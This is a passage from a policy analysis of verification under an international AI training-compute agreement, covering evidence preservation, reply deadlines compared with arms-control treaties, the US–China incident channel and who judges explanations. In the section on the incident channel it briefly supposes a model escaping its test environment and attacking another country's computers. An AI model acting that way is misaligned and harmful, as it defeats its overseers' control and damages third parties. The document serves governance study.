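A breach of the preservation duty should count as a violation in itself, even if no one can show that forbidden training took place. Otherwise, a state with incriminating records would be better off losing them than handing them over. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and that the other parties could also presume a more serious violation behind it, as in nuclear non-proliferation. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) makes a similar comparison with financial audits, where refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt.

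That presumption is too harsh to apply to every lost file, because disks also fail at honest companies. An operator that loses a record before the notice arrives should at most be in breach of the ordinary record-keeping rules. Losing one after the notice should be a breach unless the operator reports it promptly and can show an innocent cause, such as a disk failure that appears in the fault log. Operators would rarely need this defence if the agreement required two copies in separate buildings. Whoever judges the case would still have to decide separately whether forbidden training took place, but could take the missing records into account.

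### Snapshots of model weights

A preservation notice protects only what still exists when it arrives. Researchers have proposed several ways to secure evidence before any dispute, and these rely heavily on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, any change gives a different one, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. An operator can therefore give a rival the hash today and produce the file months later, and the rival can check that it is the same file.

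Shavit proposed using hashes to monitor training. Software built into each chip would interrupt the chip's work at random moments, copy the part of the model in its memory to the operator's storage, and record a hash that the operator could not alter. The operator would also keep a transcript of every training run, containing the settings, the data in the order used, and the versions of the model saved along the way. Inspectors would later read the hashes from a random sample of chips and ask for the matching transcripts. To test a transcript, they would repeat a few short stretches of training from one saved version to the next and check that the results roughly matched the saved versions.

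After an alarm, inspectors might need to examine only a few chips. Suppose each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, the rate in Shavit's examples, and a cluster of 100,000 chips trains for 2.9 days beyond the permitted limit. About a quarter of the chips would hold a snapshot from those days, so a random sample of eight would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of these chips. Snapshots from before the run crossed the limit would not show a breach. To catch a run earlier, inspectors would have to look for runs well below the limit.

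A snapshot proves that a chip held a particular piece of a model, but not how long the model had trained or on what data, so the verifier also needs a genuine transcript. In 2023, no secure method existed for proving that a transcript was genuine. Other researchers had already fooled earlier tests of training records, and Shavit left the problem to future work. Many chips already in use also lacked the necessary security features. The proposal was never ready to install and is mainly of historical interest, as a source of ideas for later designs.

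### Fingerprints of data entering and leaving

Cankaya and colleagues would record data as it passes through the cables, rather than on the chips, so their design could work with existing chips. A device on every connection between the cluster and the outside world would compute hashes of the passing data. The operator would store the data, and the verifier would receive only the hashes. Splitters that divide the light in an optical fibre would let each side monitor the other's equipment, so neither would have to trust a processor supplied by the other.

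If a question arose, the verifier would choose some hashes from the disputed hours. The operator would send the matching data to a secure facility, which would compute the hashes again. A match would prove that this was the same data that had crossed the boundary at that time. The verifier could check a random sample instead of every record. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. The verifier would also notice a missing record, because it would still have the record's hash, but no one could restore the data from the hash.

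The hashes do not show what the chips did between receiving data and sending it out. The design is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the cluster unnoticed, but it cannot by itself prevent the work. It depends on physical monitoring to confirm that the cluster has no other connection to the outside.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an operator with 100,000 chips answering users at full capacity would, in the worst case, need to store 1,260 petabytes a year (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre, and more efficient storage could greatly reduce the volume. The amount of data behind each hash also matters. The verifier could discover a single hashed word by hashing every likely candidate and comparing the results, while checking one hash of a month's traffic would mean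 re-running a month of work.

The complete device is still an untested design. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment to record the timing of trades, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Security specialists would then have to try to defeat the device.

### Re-running recorded work

Even if the data is genuine, the operator may have misdescribed how the chips produced it. A verifier can test the description by repeating the work exactly, using a method from Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. The operator has to record five things:

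1. the type of chip
2. the exact model weights
3. how the work was divided among the chips
4. the software versions
5. how many requests the chips processed together at each step.

The verifier then repeats a sample of the work on the same type of chip, or on ordinary processors running software that imitates the chip's rounding. In one test on part of a small language model, the software matched all 71 million intermediate values. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could check enough samples for strong statistical assurance, regardless of how much work the cluster did.

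An exact match proves that the declared model and set-up produce the declared output, but the verifier still needs compute accounting to check that the chips were idle for the rest of the time. A more serious limitation is that Cankaya tested only inference. Training software may add numbers in an order that varies between runs, which changes the rounding. Some developers already use methods with a fixed order, but the paper does not show that a verifier could repeat a training run exactly.

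For now, re-running is therefore better at confirming an innocent explanation than at identifying a forbidden run. If a state claimed that 250,000 missing chip-hours were used to answer customers, the verifier could re-run a sample of those answers. The code for this is public and works for several NVIDIA chips. It needs further work to support other manufacturers' chips and to imitate the "mixture-of-experts" models that most leading developers use, in which only part of the model handles each word.

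### Keeping the evidence secret

All three methods require the operator to keep the material it least wants to share, but it can keep this material without showing it to anyone. Harack and colleagues describe files locked with two keys, one from the operator's side and one from the verifier's, so neither can open them alone. The verifier could withhold its key until the state had resolved the anomaly. This would give the operator a strong reason to cooperate, because it could not use a model it had paid to train.

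Sealing every copy of a model would be excessive for most anomalies, since a rival could then delay a legitimate product by asking more questions. In ordinary cases, the operator could seal one copy and keep using the original. It should seal every copy only if the evidence points to a forbidden model. If the operator later refused to provide its key to a sealed copy, the agreement should treat this as a refusal to produce the records.

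Some records are less sensitive than others. Harack and colleagues note that an attacker could extract data from power readings taken 1,000 times a second, but not from aggregated readings. An operator could therefore hand over hourly totals immediately and seal the detailed readings.

Someone must eventually examine the sealed files. Harack and colleagues propose a jointly trusted data centre, preferably in a neutral country, whose equipment both sides have inspected and continue to monitor. The operator would send the files to the data centre, which would check them against the earlier hashes. It would then run tests that both sides had approved, report only the results and delete the files.

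If the automated tests were inconclusive, human assessors could examine selected material and report a single yes or no for each question. They might have to accept limits on their later employment, such as being barred for some years from working for a government or a major AI company. Such access has some precedent, as Microsoft and Huawei already let governments inspect their source code at controlled sites.

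Each side might also want the right to erase the data centre's memory if it feared theft. Erasing it would protect secrets but could destroy evidence, so the sealed originals should stay with the operator and only copies should travel. Moving the copies could take longer than the deadlines allow. By Cankaya and colleagues' worst-case figures, 36 disputed hours at a 100,000-chip cluster would produce about five petabytes of data, which would take seven weeks to send over a ten-gigabit connection. The verifier would therefore have to choose samples, or the operator would have to deliver the data on disks.

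An early agreement might have to preserve sealed records before anyone has built a place to check them. Harack and colleagues think construction could begin immediately, but they know of no public solution to the security problems. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". The records would still be useful in the meantime, because a state has less reason to lie if it knows its rival may open them later.

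### Would continuous recording make the questions unnecessary?

If every cluster recorded its work continuously and a trusted facility could check the records, states would not need a clarification ladder for some anomalies. Software could compare the records with the declaration and report violations directly. A complete job record would settle many questions about idle chips or changed schedules before anyone sent a formal request.

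Authentic records can still be ambiguous. They might show the same stretch of training twice, and someone would have to establish whether a fault had forced a restart. Harack and colleagues caution that inspecting all the data that crosses a data centre's boundary would not fully reveal what the data means, and they expect automated checks to need human judgment in some cases. Recording equipment can also fail, and the operator would have to explain the gap in the records. Undeclared sites would have no such equipment, so doubts about them would still begin with intelligence or a tip.

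If good records keep the evidence safe, a state can take longer to explain a training run that has already ended. Preserving records doesn't make the deadline for an ongoing run less urgent, because it doesn't stop the run.

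## What timetables have been proposed for AI, and how do they compare with other treaties?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) appears to be the only organisation to have published a draft AI agreement with fixed deadlines for answering a suspicion. Both versions, from September and November 2025, give the state being questioned 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it. International rules on nuclear tests and troop movements allow only 48 hours for an explanation.

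### MIRI's five-day deadline

Both versions put the deadlines in Article XI, which has three steps:

1. A state notifies the state it suspects, and informs the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time. The requested state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.
2. If this does not resolve the issue, the first state may ask the Council to help clarify and judge it. The Council shares any relevant information it holds. It may also ask the agreement's technical staff to compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
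3. If the Council decides that a violation took place, it can respond with measures ranging from extra monitoring to sanctions.

A state can use the procedure to query an ambiguous situation, a suspected breach or the misuse of "Protective Actions", MIRI's term for sabotage, seizures or military strikes against a forbidden AI project. A government that lost a data centre to an air strike could therefore demand an explanation from the attacker within the same five days.

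Scher and colleagues, who wrote the November version, started from the ten days in Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention. They shortened this to five days because digital developments can spread quickly, and added that even five "may need to be adjusted downward". They give no separate reason for the 36 hours. In the September version on If Anyone Builds It, MIRI's staff describe many of their numbers as guesses that need further study.

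Scher and colleagues also hope the process will be fast enough that states wait for a ruling before taking Protective Actions. This is a separate test for a deadline, in addition to whether the evidence will survive or the run will finish. A deadline would fail this test if a frightened government acted before the ruling, even if the suspected state was innocent and answered on time. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a state from acting when it thinks its security requires it.

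If five days proved too long, the parties might struggle to shorten the reply deadline quickly. Under the September version, the Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of monitored clusters and the limits on research when waiting would create a security risk, but cannot change the reply deadline this way. These emergency changes last 30 days unless the Council approves them for longer. An agreement that allows emergency changes to the threshold should also allow them to the deadline, since a lower threshold leaves less time to reply.

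### What the draft leaves out

Article XI is shorter than the Chemical Weapons Convention procedure it adapts, and it omits some important details. The Convention requires a state to explain how the information in its reply resolves the concern. MIRI's drafts require only "clarification", so a state could send a vague letter on the fifth day and claim to have complied. The drafts also don't specify when the five days begin. The period presumably starts at the notification, but a state that counted from its own acknowledgement would have six and a half days.

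Under MIRI's procedure, the Council hears about every concern at the start, so there is no private first stage. This saves time if the reply is inadequate, because the Council members already know the case. But a government that only wants to ask about a puzzling meter reading may hesitate to do so in front of the Council.

The largest gap comes after day five. Article XI sets no deadline for the Council's decision, for the technical staff's work or for a second reply. One rule in the September version might help, because it requires the Council to vote if it cannot reach consensus within 24 hours. The rule begins by referring to all matters of substance, but then provides only for accepting or rejecting "changes", and it directly follows a passage on changing thresholds. A state facing an adverse ruling could therefore argue that the rule does not apply to compliance cases. Even if it does,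 the 24 hours would start only once the Council had a decision to consider.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar gap, but a dissatisfied state can at least turn to the full membership after 60 days. MIRI's Article XI has no such appeal. If the Council stalled, a worried state would have to wait, apply its own pressure or use force, which the process is supposed to prevent. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues quote a provision of the Convention that lets its Council recommend a time limit for settling a dispute. Their own text omits that power, although adding it would take only a sentence.

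### Whether five days suits MIRI's thresholds

The November version would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but smaller training runs would be unrestricted. Scher and colleagues set these limits low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They estimate that training two existing models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so both would exceed the 10²⁴ limit.

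At the 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could match the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 in 28 hours and that of gpt-oss-120B in 35. Either run would be over before the state had to acknowledge a question about it. A five-day reply would arrive before a new run reached 10²⁴ FLOP only if the cluster had no more than about 5,800 H100-equivalents, and at that size there would be no time left to judge the reply.

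The mismatch is less serious because the drafts would monitor every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents rather than rely on letters to control large ones. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips and could report a problem within hours. The five-day deadline works better for a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents, which would need 29 days to reach the limit. The deadline is therefore weakest when a large declared cluster is under suspicion and the inspectors cannot determine or agree on what it is running.

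The drafts also narrow the acceptable explanations. Under the September version, the parties must assume that any unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a state could not defend a large run by saying it was training a harmless medical model. It would have to show that the run never happened, stayed within the limits or had approval.

An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), also proposes a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, along with a hotline between national leaders. It would require states in a dispute to consult each other, but sets no deadline for their replies. Instead, each state would have to be able to stop a dangerous training run before it crosses the threshold or immediately afterwards, and test its emergency plan regularly.

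Miotti's standard adjusts automatically to the size of a cluster, unlike a fixed number of days. However, it works only if the government concerned wants to stop the run. A state that had secretly ordered the training could pass every drill and still let the run finish. Another government would then need a right to an answer by a set deadline, which Miotti's draft does not include.

### Nuclear tests: answers within 48 hours

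The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows that negotiators can shorten the chemical weapons timetable without redesigning it. The same forum in Geneva negotiated both treaties, and their clarification procedures are very similar. Under Article IV of the test-ban treaty, a state must answer another state's question within 48 hours, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the question goes through the Executive Council, the Council has 24 hours to forward it, the state has 48 hours to answer, and the Council has another 24 hours to pass on the reply. A state that asks directly and then through the Council should have two answers within six days, compared with 22 under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

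A state can also request an on-site inspection without asking a question first. Once the Council receives the request, it must decide within 96 hours, and inspectors must reach the country within six days. Meanwhile, the Director-General asks the suspected state for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours. The state therefore prepares its answer while the Council considers the case. Under MIRI's drafts, by contrast, the Council normally judges a case only after clarification has failed.

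The treaty's deadlines are short because the evidence fades quickly. An underground explosion can release xenon-133, a radioactive gas, half of which decays about every five days. Just under half would be left on day six, when inspectors are due, but only about 5 per cent would remain after 22 days. Small aftershocks, which help inspectors locate the explosion, also become rarer. Other traces last longer, and inspectors have much more time once they arrive. An inspection can take 60 days, and the Council can extend it by up to 70 more.

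An AI agreement could copy this combination of quick access and a slower investigation, but the parties would also have to decide what happens to the cluster during the 48 hours, because the suspected activity may still be under way. The test-ban treaty doesn't need such a rule because its 48 hours protect the evidence of an explosion that is already over.

The 48-hour deadline has no track record because the treaty has not entered into force. Entry into force requires ratification by 44 named states, and several, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The treaty's monitoring stations already operate, but no government has ever had a legal duty to answer a question under Article IV.

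### Nuclear safeguards: quick access, slow explanations

The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA adopted as a model in 1997, gives its inspectors access to more places and information than ordinary safeguards agreements do. Its rules for access are very different from its rules for explanations. For access, inspectors normally have to give 24 hours' notice. If they are already on the site for another inspection, two hours can be enough, and in exceptional cases they can give even less.

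The Protocol sets no general deadline for explaining a discrepancy. When the IAEA has a question, it must give the state a chance to clarify the matter before drawing a conclusion. The state normally gets this chance before the IAEA requests access, but the IAEA can request access first if a delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, for example because someone might clean the building.

This arrangement protects evidence well but allows disputes to drag on. In 2019, inspectors found particles of processed uranium at an undeclared site in Iran. In 2025, the IAEA was still reporting that Iran had given no credible explanation. The samples remained useful because uranium particles last far longer than diplomatic disputes. A similar delay over an AI cluster could span several generations of models.

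Under the Protocol, when one state reports exporting certain nuclear equipment to another, the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm that it arrived, and that state has 60 days to reply. An AI agreement could use the same check for chip shipments, but it would need a shorter deadline. Nuclear equipment may take years to become part of a working plant, whereas a buyer can install AI chips and start using them within weeks.

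### Unusual troop movements: a reply, then a meeting

The Vienna Document is a set of political commitments, not a treaty, among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. It lets a state ask another to explain unusual military activity, such as an unannounced build-up of troops. The request must give the cause of concern and, as far as possible, the type and location of the activity. The other state must answer the questions raised within 48 hours. If the requesting state is still worried, it can ask for a meeting, which must take place within another 48 hours. Either state can also ask for a meeting of all the members, with the same time limit.

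These deadlines are short because an army in position can attack within days, and because a neighbour that mistakes an exercise for an attack may mobilise its own forces. They have little to do with collecting evidence, since tanks in a field are easy to photograph. A secret training run could create similar pressure to respond quickly, especially if other governments thought the finished model would give its owner a military advantage.

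Ukraine used the procedure on 11 February 2022 to ask Russia about the forces near its borders. Russia did not answer within 48 hours, and Ukraine requested a meeting of the member states. Russia invaded on 24 February. The deadline established 11 days before the invasion that Russia would not explain itself, although it could not make Russia answer or hold its army back. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, Russia would have had until 21 February to answer.

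### One cluster under every timetable

Suppose a state declares that a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents only runs finished models for customers, but power and network readings suggest that it is training a new model. Another state sends a request the same day, and each later step takes as long as the rules allow. The table shows how much training the cluster could complete by each deadline, assuming that the suspicion is correct and that the training run started on the day of the request and uses every chip. At 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster performs about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day.

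| Day | What is due under each timetable | FLOP completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Additional Protocol: inspectors can enter after normal notice | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 1.5 | MIRI: acknowledgement | 5.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | Test-ban treaty and Vienna Document: first reply | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 | Vienna Document: meeting of the two states | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 | MIRI: clarification | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 | Test-ban treaty: second reply, through the Council | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
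| 10 | Chemical Weapons Convention: first reply | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 22 | Chemical Weapons Convention: second reply, through the Council | 7.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 60 | Chemical Weapons Convention: ordinary appeal to the Conference, if the state went straight to the Council | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |

Which of these timetables are fast enough depends on the threshold. The cluster passes 10²⁴ FLOP after seven hours, before anything in the table is due. It passes 10²⁵ after 70 hours, so a 48-hour reply would arrive in time but MIRI's five-day clarification would not. It passes 10²⁶ on day 29, nearly three weeks after even the ten-day chemical weapons reply would be due, but the run would have finished a month before the ordinary appeal on day 60.

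After a reply arrives, the parties still need time to judge it and shut the training down. With a threshold of 10²⁵, a reply that took 48 hours would leave 22 hours for this, less than the 30 hours assumed earlier. The parties would have to start judging the case before the reply arrived, as the test-ban treaty's Council does when it considers an inspection.

If the suspicion is wrong, the operator may have switched to a much larger model that has to be spread across many chips, which would produce the heavy internal traffic that monitors associate with training. On the earlier estimate of 45 hours for a full answer, a well-prepared operator would meet a 48-hour deadline with three hours to spare and MIRI's deadline with three days to spare. An unprepared operator would miss both deadlines.

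MIRI's five-day limit is therefore reasonable for a full explanation from a competent operator, but too long to be the only protection against a run at a large cluster. A 48-hour limit is closer to what is needed for the cluster in this example, but honest states would send more late or incomplete replies.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to create a direct line for AI incidents but published no timetable for using it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements that both governments issued after their presidents met in Washington in September 2026. The American statement announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and an agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" is short for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for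 AI.

The Chinese version is almost the same. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue and the channel as the seventh of eight items, and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". Neither government defined an incident, named an office to respond or set a deadline for replies. The Chinese list also includes a separate plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

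On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a direct alert channel for serious incidents and said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

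The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's Russian-language state news report, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their wider relationship. Afterwards, Bessent emphasised the presidents' understanding on military AI, but his remarks, as reported by AsiaOne, did not mention the incident channel. Neither side has explained how the military understanding will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

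The channel was also designed for a different purpose. EconoTimes reports that Bessent wanted each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. If an American model escaped its test environment and attacked Chinese computers, Washington would alert Beijing. A clarification request goes the other way, from the government that has noticed something to the one that must explain it. In the example above, no model has escaped or caused damage, so it is unclear whether the suspected training would count as an incident. Beijing could still use the line to ask about it, but nothing published so far would oblige Washington to answer.

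The line could nevertheless become the first step of a clarification ladder, because a four-hour acknowledgement requires a known contact who is awake and has the authority to reply. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular test messages would help build that habit and show how long each side takes to respond. According to AsiaOne, Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could agree there on a list of reportable incidents, a round-the-clock office on each side and a time limit for acknowledging messages, without settling any limits on training.

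## Who decides whether an explanation is satisfactory?

All of these timetables end with someone deciding whether the reply is good enough. In the earlier example, where a 100,000-chip cluster could finish the run in 70 hours, the timetable allowed one day for that decision. Rival governments will often disagree about whether a reply is good enough, and a day is too short to choose a judge, so the agreement has to name one in advance.

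### Three judgments in one

Assessing an explanation involves judging whether the facts in it are true, whether they account for the anomaly, and whether what happened broke the agreement.

Suppose 250,000 chip-hours are missing from a monthly balance. The state replies that a permitted training run crashed, and that engineers restarted it from an old saved copy and repeated the lost work. An assessor first has to use the fault log and the saved copies to check that the crash happened, and then compare the amount of repeated work with the missing amount. If the restart repeated only 40,000 chip-hours of work, the reply is true but leaves 210,000 unexplained.

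Even a true and complete explanation can reveal a violation. The 250,000 chip-hours amount to about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If the run would have taken 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP without the crash, the repeated work brings the total to just over the training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Whether repeated work counts depends on how the agreement defines a training run. Scher and colleagues define one as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, which seems to include repeated steps. A state could still argue that work lost in a crash never improved the model, and engineers cannot settle that argument by reading logs.

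The agreement should also say how sure the judge must be. The investigators who examined chemical attacks in Syria looked for "reasonable grounds to believe" that the government was responsible, a lower standard than criminal courts use. The IAEA asks whether an explanation is technically credible. An AI agreement could require only that an explanation be more likely than not to be true and complete, because a mistake at that stage usually leads to a few more days of questions. A finding that a state broke the agreement should require stronger evidence, because it can lead to sanctions or worse.

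### Five possible judges

The table compares the main candidates. The entries are rough assessments for a dispute about a large cluster.

| Judge | Speed | Expertise | Likely bias | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting state | Hours | High in a few countries, low in most | Rivalry, or reluctance to offend an ally | Its own intelligence, but few of the other side's records |
| Technical secretariat | Hours to days | High, if it can recruit engineers | Loyalty to its own instruments, and pressure from funders | Monitoring data and inspection results |
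| Standing expert panel | Days | High | Depends on who appoints the members | Sealed records, if both sides clear the members in advance |
| Political council | Days to months | Low | Alliances | Mostly summaries |
| Court | Weeks to years | High on law, low on chips | Probably the least | Whatever the parties submit |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the requesting state decides whether a reply is adequate. Applied to AI compute, this rule would suit a state with a strong intelligence service, which can compare the reply with information it would not share. It would work badly for a small state that cannot interpret a cluster's logs, and it would let a hostile state keep asking questions to delay a competitor.

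A secretariat's staff would know the monitoring equipment best, but if their own equipment raised the alarm, they may be slow to accept that a meter was wrong. A separate panel avoids this problem, but its members need to be ready to start. The parties could approve a list of engineers in advance and draw three or five names from it for each case. The September draft on If Anyone Builds It does something similar for inspections, with standing lists of inspectors acceptable to both the requesting state and the state being inspected.

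A council of governments is poorly placed to read fault logs. Its advantage is authority, since its members would have to impose any penalty.

Courts are the most independent option, but they are slow and need the parties' consent. Scher and colleagues point out that the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages states to take disputes to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between governments. The court can issue urgent orders, but in 2022 it took 18 days to order Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, and Russia ignored the order. Neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction, so both would have to consent to its jurisdiction in the agreement itself. A court would be more useful for questions about the agreement's meaning, such as whether repeated work counts towards the threshold. Even if a ruling came a year later,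 too late to help with the case that prompted it, it would settle the point for later cases.

### Syria: experts doubted, states voted

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect for Syria in October 2013, and Syria declared its weapons and factories. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty, soon found gaps in the declaration. From 2014, its Declaration Assessment Team, a group of experts from the secretariat, questioned Syrian officials about these gaps.

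By 2016, the OPCW was reporting that Syria had not adequately explained signs of four chemical warfare agents. Syria had amended its declaration, but the secretariat could not verify the reasons it gave for doing so. The OPCW blamed this partly on a lack of original documents and access to the programme's senior leaders. It also found some explanations scientifically or technically implausible, and its experts could reject those without more documents. An engineer would likewise not need logs to reject a claim that 500 chips had done the work of 5,000.

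The questioning went on for years, with interruptions. UN News' *'Gaps, inconsistencies and discrepancies' continue over Syria's chemical weapons stance* describes failed efforts in 2022 to arrange the 25th round of talks. The 27th round took place in May 2024 (OPCW, 2024). The experts could report that an answer was inadequate but had no power to decide what should follow.

The states reached their finding through a separate team, which the treaty's members set up in 2018 to identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. In April 2020, the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017. On 9 July 2020, the Executive Council adopted a decision against Syria by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*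 (2020). Russia, China and Iran voted against it, SpaceWar reported.

According to *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany), the Council reasoned that if Syria had used these weapons, its declaration must have been incomplete. It gave Syria 90 days to declare what it had left out and resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did neither, and on 21 April 2021 the full membership voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its right to vote and hold office in the organisation. This was the first such suspension in the OPCW's history, according to *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021).

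Six years of unsatisfactory explanations had not led to a finding, but one followed three months after evidence of attacks. If an AI agreement required the same kind of proof, a finding might not be possible until somebody had used the forbidden model.

The experts' doubts proved justified after President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and the new authorities opened sites and handed over documents. In May 2026 inspectors reported finding dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). They also had information that more than 100 undeclared locations might have been involved in the programme. The technical work was slow even with a cooperative government. Inspectors took four samples from buried barrels on 11 January 2026, but the secretariat did not give Syria a summary of the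 laboratory results until 11 May.

On 9 July 2026 the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, in a decision that 67 states co-sponsored, DW reported. Only 7 of the 26 issues the experts had raised since 2014 had been resolved. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete every measure first, but in November 2025 the members had let the Council consider progress instead. Abdulghany stresses that the July decision did not accept the declaration as complete. Governments rewarded cooperation while the technical questions stayed open. Inspectors kept working, and in August they verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

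This was a reasonable political choice, but it would have been confusing if the Council had also been responsible for the technical verdict. Under an AI agreement, governments might similarly want to let a cluster reopen before anyone had explained every missing chip-hour. They could do so openly if the experts' assessment stayed on record separately.

### Iran: ten weeks for the experts, three years for the states

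Similarly, the IAEA's staff assess a state's explanations, and its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, decides whether the state has complied.

After the 2019 discovery at an undeclared Iranian site, the IAEA also found uranium particles at other sites. In March 2022 it agreed on a timetable with Iran. Iran would send written explanations by 20 March, the IAEA would reply with any questions within two weeks, and the two sides would meet within another week. On 30 May, about ten weeks after Iran's deadline, the IAEA reported that Iran had not given technically credible explanations for the particles at three sites.

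Iran had suggested that outsiders might have contaminated sites deliberately. Sabotage could explain the particles, but it is hard to confirm or disprove. An AI company could similarly claim that hackers had used its chips, and the panel would then have to look for evidence of a break-in.

In 2023, the IAEA said it had no further questions about the particles at Marivan, a site in Iran, because Iran had offered a possible explanation for them. It did not withdraw its own assessment of what Iran had done there. An expert panel should also be able to end an inquiry because an explanation is plausible, without certifying that it is true.

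The Board passed several resolutions urging Iran to cooperate, and in November 2024 it asked for a comprehensive report. The IAEA circulated the report on 31 May 2025. On 12 June, the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The vote came 12 days after the report but three years after the experts rejected Iran's explanations, and most of that delay came before governments were ready to ask for a finding.

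The Board based its finding on Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material, so it did not have to establish where every particle had come from. This resembles the earlier suggestion that refusing to cooperate should itself be a violation.

Israel began air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites the day after the vote, and the United States followed nine days later. The sequence shows that a formal finding may come too late to keep a dispute inside the institution that made it, though it does not show that the vote caused the strikes.

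### How the voting rule changes the result

Most bodies decide by some form of majority. How they treat abstentions matters because many governments prefer to abstain when a vote would offend an important partner. The OPCW's Executive Council needs two-thirds of all its members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Abstentions are not counted in the full OPCW membership, which needs two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, or in the IAEA's Board, which usually needs a simple majority of those votes.

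Under consensus, a decision passes only if no member objects. The table applies three rules to the votes on Syria and Iran.

| Decision | For, against, abstaining | Two-thirds of votes cast | Two-thirds of all members | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW Council on Syria, July 2020 | 29, 3, 9 | Passes | Passes (28 needed) | Fails |
| OPCW members on Syria, April 2021 | 87, 15, 34 | Passes | Fails (129 needed) | Fails |
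| IAEA Board on Iran, June 2025 | 19, 3, 11 | Passes | Fails (24 needed) | Fails |

All three decisions had far more supporters than opponents, but none would have passed by consensus, and two would have failed if they had needed the votes of two-thirds of all members.

The losing side may reject the result of a majority vote. A speaker in the Security Council complained that the 2021 vote on Syria broke with the OPCW's long practice of consensus, according to a United Nations meeting record. Quinn and Masterson report that many opponents questioned the legitimacy of the investigators or thought the organisation had become politicised, and that Russia accused Western governments of seeking regime change. Syria's allies might have been more willing to accept a consensus decision, but negotiators had already tried and failed to reach one.

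Under reverse consensus, an expert report takes effect unless every member objects, including the state that the report favours. The World Trade Organization (WTO) adopted this rule for its dispute rulings in 1995. Under the earlier trade agreement, a government that lost a case could block the ruling. All three findings in the table would have taken effect under reverse consensus if a panel of experts had made them, because each had at least 19 supporters.

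Under reverse consensus, a government can't block a ruling with its vote alone, but it can still try to block the appointment of the experts who make the rulings. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, it had too few members to hear cases. A losing government could then again keep a ruling from taking effect, by filing an appeal that nobody was able to decide. An AI agreement that used reverse consensus would need a full list of panel members from the first day, and members should stay in office until someone replaces them.

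An agreement could also exclude the disputing states from the decision. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this only when its Council decides whether to stop a challenge inspection; both states may take part when the Council later reviews the inspectors' report. In 1992, European governments used a rule called "consensus minus one" to suspend Yugoslavia from their security conference without its agreement.

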